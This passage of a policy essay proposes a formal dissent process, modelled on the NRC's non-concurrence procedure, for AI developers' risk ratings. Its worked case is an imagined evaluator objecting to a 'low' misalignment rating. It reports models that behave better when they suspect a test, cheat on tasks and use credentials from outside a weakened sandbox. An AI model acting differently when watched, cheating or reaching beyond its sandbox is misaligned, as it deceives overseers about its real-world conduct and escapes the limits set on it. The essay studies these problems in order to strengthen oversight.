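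Her concern is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it detects a possible test will look safer than it is. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned possible testing more often than those of other recent Claude models. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behavior in real use harder to predict.

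The company also looked for suspicions that the model did not voice. It used tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge scored each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the suspicion had affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema found little or no estimate in the system card of how the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or even whether it made it better or worse.

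In Section A of her form, the imagined evaluator writes that the company cannot support a "low" rating without this estimate. As an alternative, she proposes running the same scenarios with and without signs that they are tests and publishing both results. Until then, she wants the system card to label the rating provisional.

She would have had some outside evidence soon after the release. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat and, in half of the comparison, added a line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behavior. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse.

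| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the old model cheated nearly eight times as often as the new one. Without the added line, the old model cheated less than twice as often. If other tests work the same way, the evaluator should worry most about comparisons between versions, because a model can appear to improve when it has mainly become better at recognizing tests.

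This is weak evidence on its own. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative. It covers one artificial task and one added line, which peralice picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post. Being told about a test also differs from suspecting one.

### How much could the tests understate the risk?

One of Anthropic's tests used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec. The evaluator wants to know what the rate would be if the model never suspected a test. A simple formula is:

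*observed rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests affected by suspicion × reduction in those tests)*

In peralice's experiment, the added line cut cheating by about 79%, from 34% to 7%. Suppose suspicion has the same effect in the sandbox tests.

| Share of sandbox tests affected by suspicion | Real rate implied by an observed 3.1% |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.1% |
| 43% | 4.7% |
| All | 15% |

These are illustrations, not estimates, because the 43% and the 79% come from different sets of tests. The dispute is about how many tests are affected by suspicion. If it is 43%, the correction is small and unlikely to change anyone's mind about the model. If it is almost all of them, the real rate could be about five times the observed one. Both sides would have room to argue, because the system card, according to cheema, left the prevalence of evaluation awareness unclear.

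The evaluator can also use the calculation to work out how large an experiment she needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3.1% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 90 scenarios with signs of a test and 90 without. To detect a difference between 3.1% and 4.7%, she would need about 2,300 of each. The company could therefore check for a large effect quickly, even if detecting a small one took much longer.

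The difficult part would be writing scenarios that the model treats as real. If it treats both versions as possible tests, the experiment will show little difference and may give false reassurance.

### The summary, recirculation and the answer

Suppose the company follows the NRC's 2020 steps. A coordinator condenses the evaluator's form into a summary, which the evaluator must agree to. If the summary reads "the system card does not discuss evaluation awareness enough", the company can reply that the card already discusses it enough and perhaps add a paragraph. The evaluator should insist on something like "the tests do not support a low rating, because nobody has estimated how the model behaves when it thinks its actions are real". To answer that, someone has to produce an estimate or explain why the rating does not depend on one.

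The form then goes back to everyone who contributed to the determination. The people who measured the 43% might read it and withdraw their own concurrence. Or they might point out that she has misunderstood the score, so the company would not have to answer an objection based on a mistake.

The process is harder to apply to outside evaluators. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drafted a summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card on how well the model could do AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final version (METR, 2026). That sign-off resembles concurrence, but it covers only METR's own area. The NRC excludes contractors from its process, but an AI developer that relies on a few outside experts might do better to let them see a dissent and respond to it.

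Under the NRC's rule, the manager one level above the signer would answer the evaluator. If the RSO signs the determination, that manager is the chief executive, who may have promised the model to customers. If the RSO and the chief executive both sign, as they do for a Risk Report, only the Board is above them. A Board member could answer with help from a coordinator from the company's internal Stress-Testing Team. That team could already read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview.

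A serious answer would have to trace how much of the rating depends on the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which covers earlier models, supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight main claims. The third is that severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and Anthropic gives four reasons for it:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely.
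- Experiments with deliberately bad training suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is also "somewhat unlikely" that the training these models received produced it.
- The company's alignment assessment, which includes behavioral tests, makes it unlikely.

The dissent mainly undermines the last reason. Without that reason, the conclusion of "very unlikely" rests on one judgment of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely", which may not be enough. More would then depend on Anthropic's safeguards, such as its monitoring of how staff use the models. But Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that these would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have this kind of misalignment.

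The company can reply that it never hid the problem, since its August report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. This reply is fair but incomplete, because listing a limitation does not show that the rating would still be justified if the limitation turned out to be serious.

In the imagined case, the Board member keeps the rating but orders the small experiment and adds its result to the system card. The evaluator continues to non-concur because the experiment could not rule out a smaller effect. She gets more than John Ma or Michael Peck did, mainly because her request took few resources to meet.

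### What the record would show

The company's internal copy of the determination would list the evaluator as not concurring, and her form would stay with it. If a later incident showed that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse in real use, the company could check the form to see whether it had the right evidence in November. Incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests had already made Anthropic less certain about alignment risk, so it had raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" by the time it released Fable 5.1.

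Under the current policy, Anthropic must document reports that someone has broken the policy, along with its findings. An evaluator who thinks a rating is too optimistic is not necessarily reporting a violation, so this requirement may not cover her objection. Anthropic might keep her comments as internal feedback if they concerned a Risk Report, but no published rule guarantees that it would keep comments on a system card.

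Publication would be a separate decision, as it is at the NRC. At a minimum, the company could disclose in the system card that one reviewer did not concur and briefly explain why. It could also publish the form with redactions. The Responsible Scaling Policy already requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction in a Risk Report and to try to give a brief reason, so the same rule could cover dissents.

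The August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. If the company can publish that review, it could presumably publish an employee's as well.

### What the NRC has that a company may lack

A company could adopt the form, the agreed summary, the neutral coordinator and recirculation within weeks, without any legislation. It would first need to name the people who must concur on a determination and decide what each of them is vouching for, because employees can't non-concur, only complain, if they have no defined role in concurrence.

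Other parts of the process depend on institutions outside it. Anthropic has partial substitutes for some of them:

| What supports the NRC's process | Nearest equivalent at Anthropic | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal employees' job protections | A promise to protect people who report breaches of the policy from retaliation | A dissent about a judgment may not allege a breach |
| The Inspector General | A choice of who receives a report, including a Board member if it concerns the RSO; a yearly outside review | The outside review covers procedures, not whether decisions were right |
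| Records and freedom of information laws | At least 200 employees can read the full Risk Report | The public has no right to request a dissent |
| The Commission | The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | They normally receive the feedback after the decision |

Job protection probably matters most. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss an employee without giving a reason, while a federal agency normally has to justify a dismissal. Even with this protection, many NRC filers believed dissenting had hurt their careers. A company that copied only the form should therefore expect few people to use it. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, which would help someone who had already decided to leave.

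Too much also depends on the RSO, who approves deployments, interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. If an employee objects to a determination, the person who signed it may also decide whether it complied with the policy. Anthropic has reduced this problem by letting staff report violations to at least one executive who does not work under the RSO. In March 2026 it also announced a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations (Anthropic 2026, list of updates).

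The Board and the Trust are the closest equivalent to the Commission. They must approve a Risk Report only if the company's case relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Otherwise, the chief executive and RSO make the decision, and the Board and the Trust learn of it and any criticism afterward. Sending them unresolved dissents before approval would be a small change to the written procedure, and it would put them in roughly the position the Commissioners had in the spent fuel case.

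A company can also change its rules much faster than the NRC can. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, while the NRC took more than seven years to finalize its first directive on non-concurrence. Fast revision lets a company fix a bad procedure sooner, but an evaluator can't be sure the protections she relied on when she filed will still be there a year later unless a law requires them.

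### What California and the EU require

Laws now cover part of this subject. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. A dissent procedure that worked at one developer might therefore influence later laws.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling certain managers or authorities about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must send monthly updates to the person who filed a report, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly.

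The imagined evaluator might not qualify, because she thinks the evidence for a "low" rating is too weak, which is different from having reasonable cause to believe the model poses a specific and substantial danger. Even if she did qualify, the law would not make the company wait for an answer before signing, and a quarterly report to the directors could arrive two months after the release.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is broader but less definite. Companies that sign it agree to promote a healthy "risk culture". The code's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, using anonymous surveys to check whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, acting on internal reports, and not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about serious risks. A non-concurrence process would be a good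 way to follow several of these examples, but the code does not require one.

Both resemble the NRC's procedures for allegations more than its non-concurrence process. They help an employee who thinks something is dangerous or illegal, but offer less to one who thinks a document's reasoning is poor.

### Delay, lawsuits and leaks

A company's managers would probably worry most about delay. If the evaluator had filed on 13 October, the NRC's old average of 59 business days would have pushed the release into January. Under the agency's new limit of 15 business days, she would have had an answer by 3 November, six days before the actual release.

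The company may have had time for this. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, so a version of the model was available for testing by then. But it was an early version, and the company might have finished its own tests and the system card much later. A dissent can't start until there is a draft to object to, so the company would need to circulate the draft determination before the final week leading up to release.

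Timing is a more serious problem for internal use, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before the public sees it. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of that model. The most concerning behaviors appeared only later, during monitored internal use. No version of the NRC's process fits into 24 hours. For decisions about wider internal use, an evaluator might need the power to request a short pause, with the full written exchange to follow while the company restricts what the model can do.

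Lawyers may object that a written dissent could be used against the developer in court. If Mythos 5.2 caused serious harm, the injured parties would look for an employee's written warning that the tests understated the risk. This concern is justified, because thirty-three environmental groups used Brian Wagner's dissent against the NRC's position within months, without having to show that he was right.

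Much of the legal exposure from written dissents exists even without a formal process, because employees also put their doubts in emails and chat messages, where nobody answers them. A non-concurrence form at least puts the company's reasons next to the objection. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The approver therefore has a reason to take a dissent seriously, because a careful answer could help the company show that it qualifies for the exception, while a careless one would make that harder.

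The company could try to protect dissents by sending them through its lawyers and claiming legal privilege. That might limit what a court sees, but it would also discourage staff from sharing dissents widely enough for colleagues to respond.

Leaks are also a risk, as Peck's case showed. A dissent about biological weapons could contain details that would help someone build one, so the company would need to keep those details in a restricted annex. If a dissent about evaluation awareness describes exactly which clues revealed the tests to the model and then becomes public, it could end up in the training data of later models and help them recognize tests. The public version should therefore describe the size of the effect and leave out the clues.

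For most other dissents, confidentiality is a weak reason not to have a process. Anthropic already shares its full Risk Reports with at least 200 people, and a form attached to the report would not need to reach anyone else.

### Would it only be a formality?

An AI company could adopt every step of the process and still approve every release, and its managers could then cite the process as evidence that they had listened. Most of the NRC dissenters whose cases are public did not get what they wanted, and an AI company has stronger financial reasons to release a model than the NRC has to issue a letter.

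Vague standards make this easier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low. But he called Anthropic's assessments of whether a new model crosses a risk threshold "a function of vibes", and wanted to know what result would have triggered the next threshold for biological risk. He also disagreed with the finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that an earlier model had crossed such a threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

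An evaluator can't easily prove that a "low" rating is wrong if nobody has defined "low". Ma had a similar difficulty with rules that required quality "commensurate with" a building's importance. But a dissent can force the company to be more precise. The imagined evaluator could ask the approver to state, before anyone runs the experiment, what difference between the two sets of scenarios would change the rating. If the approver says 10 percentage points and the result is 12, the company will find it much harder to publish "low" without an explanation.

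A dissent can also be useful when the rating stays the same. After publishing its April risk update, Anthropic clarified a passage about whether it could keep future risks low. In the current text, the company's belief in an "achievable path" applies only to the alignment failures it had already identified in Mythos Preview. A reviewer who objected to the original wording before approval could have prevented the misunderstanding with very little effort, as the three NRC project managers tried to do with their extra paragraphs in 2013.
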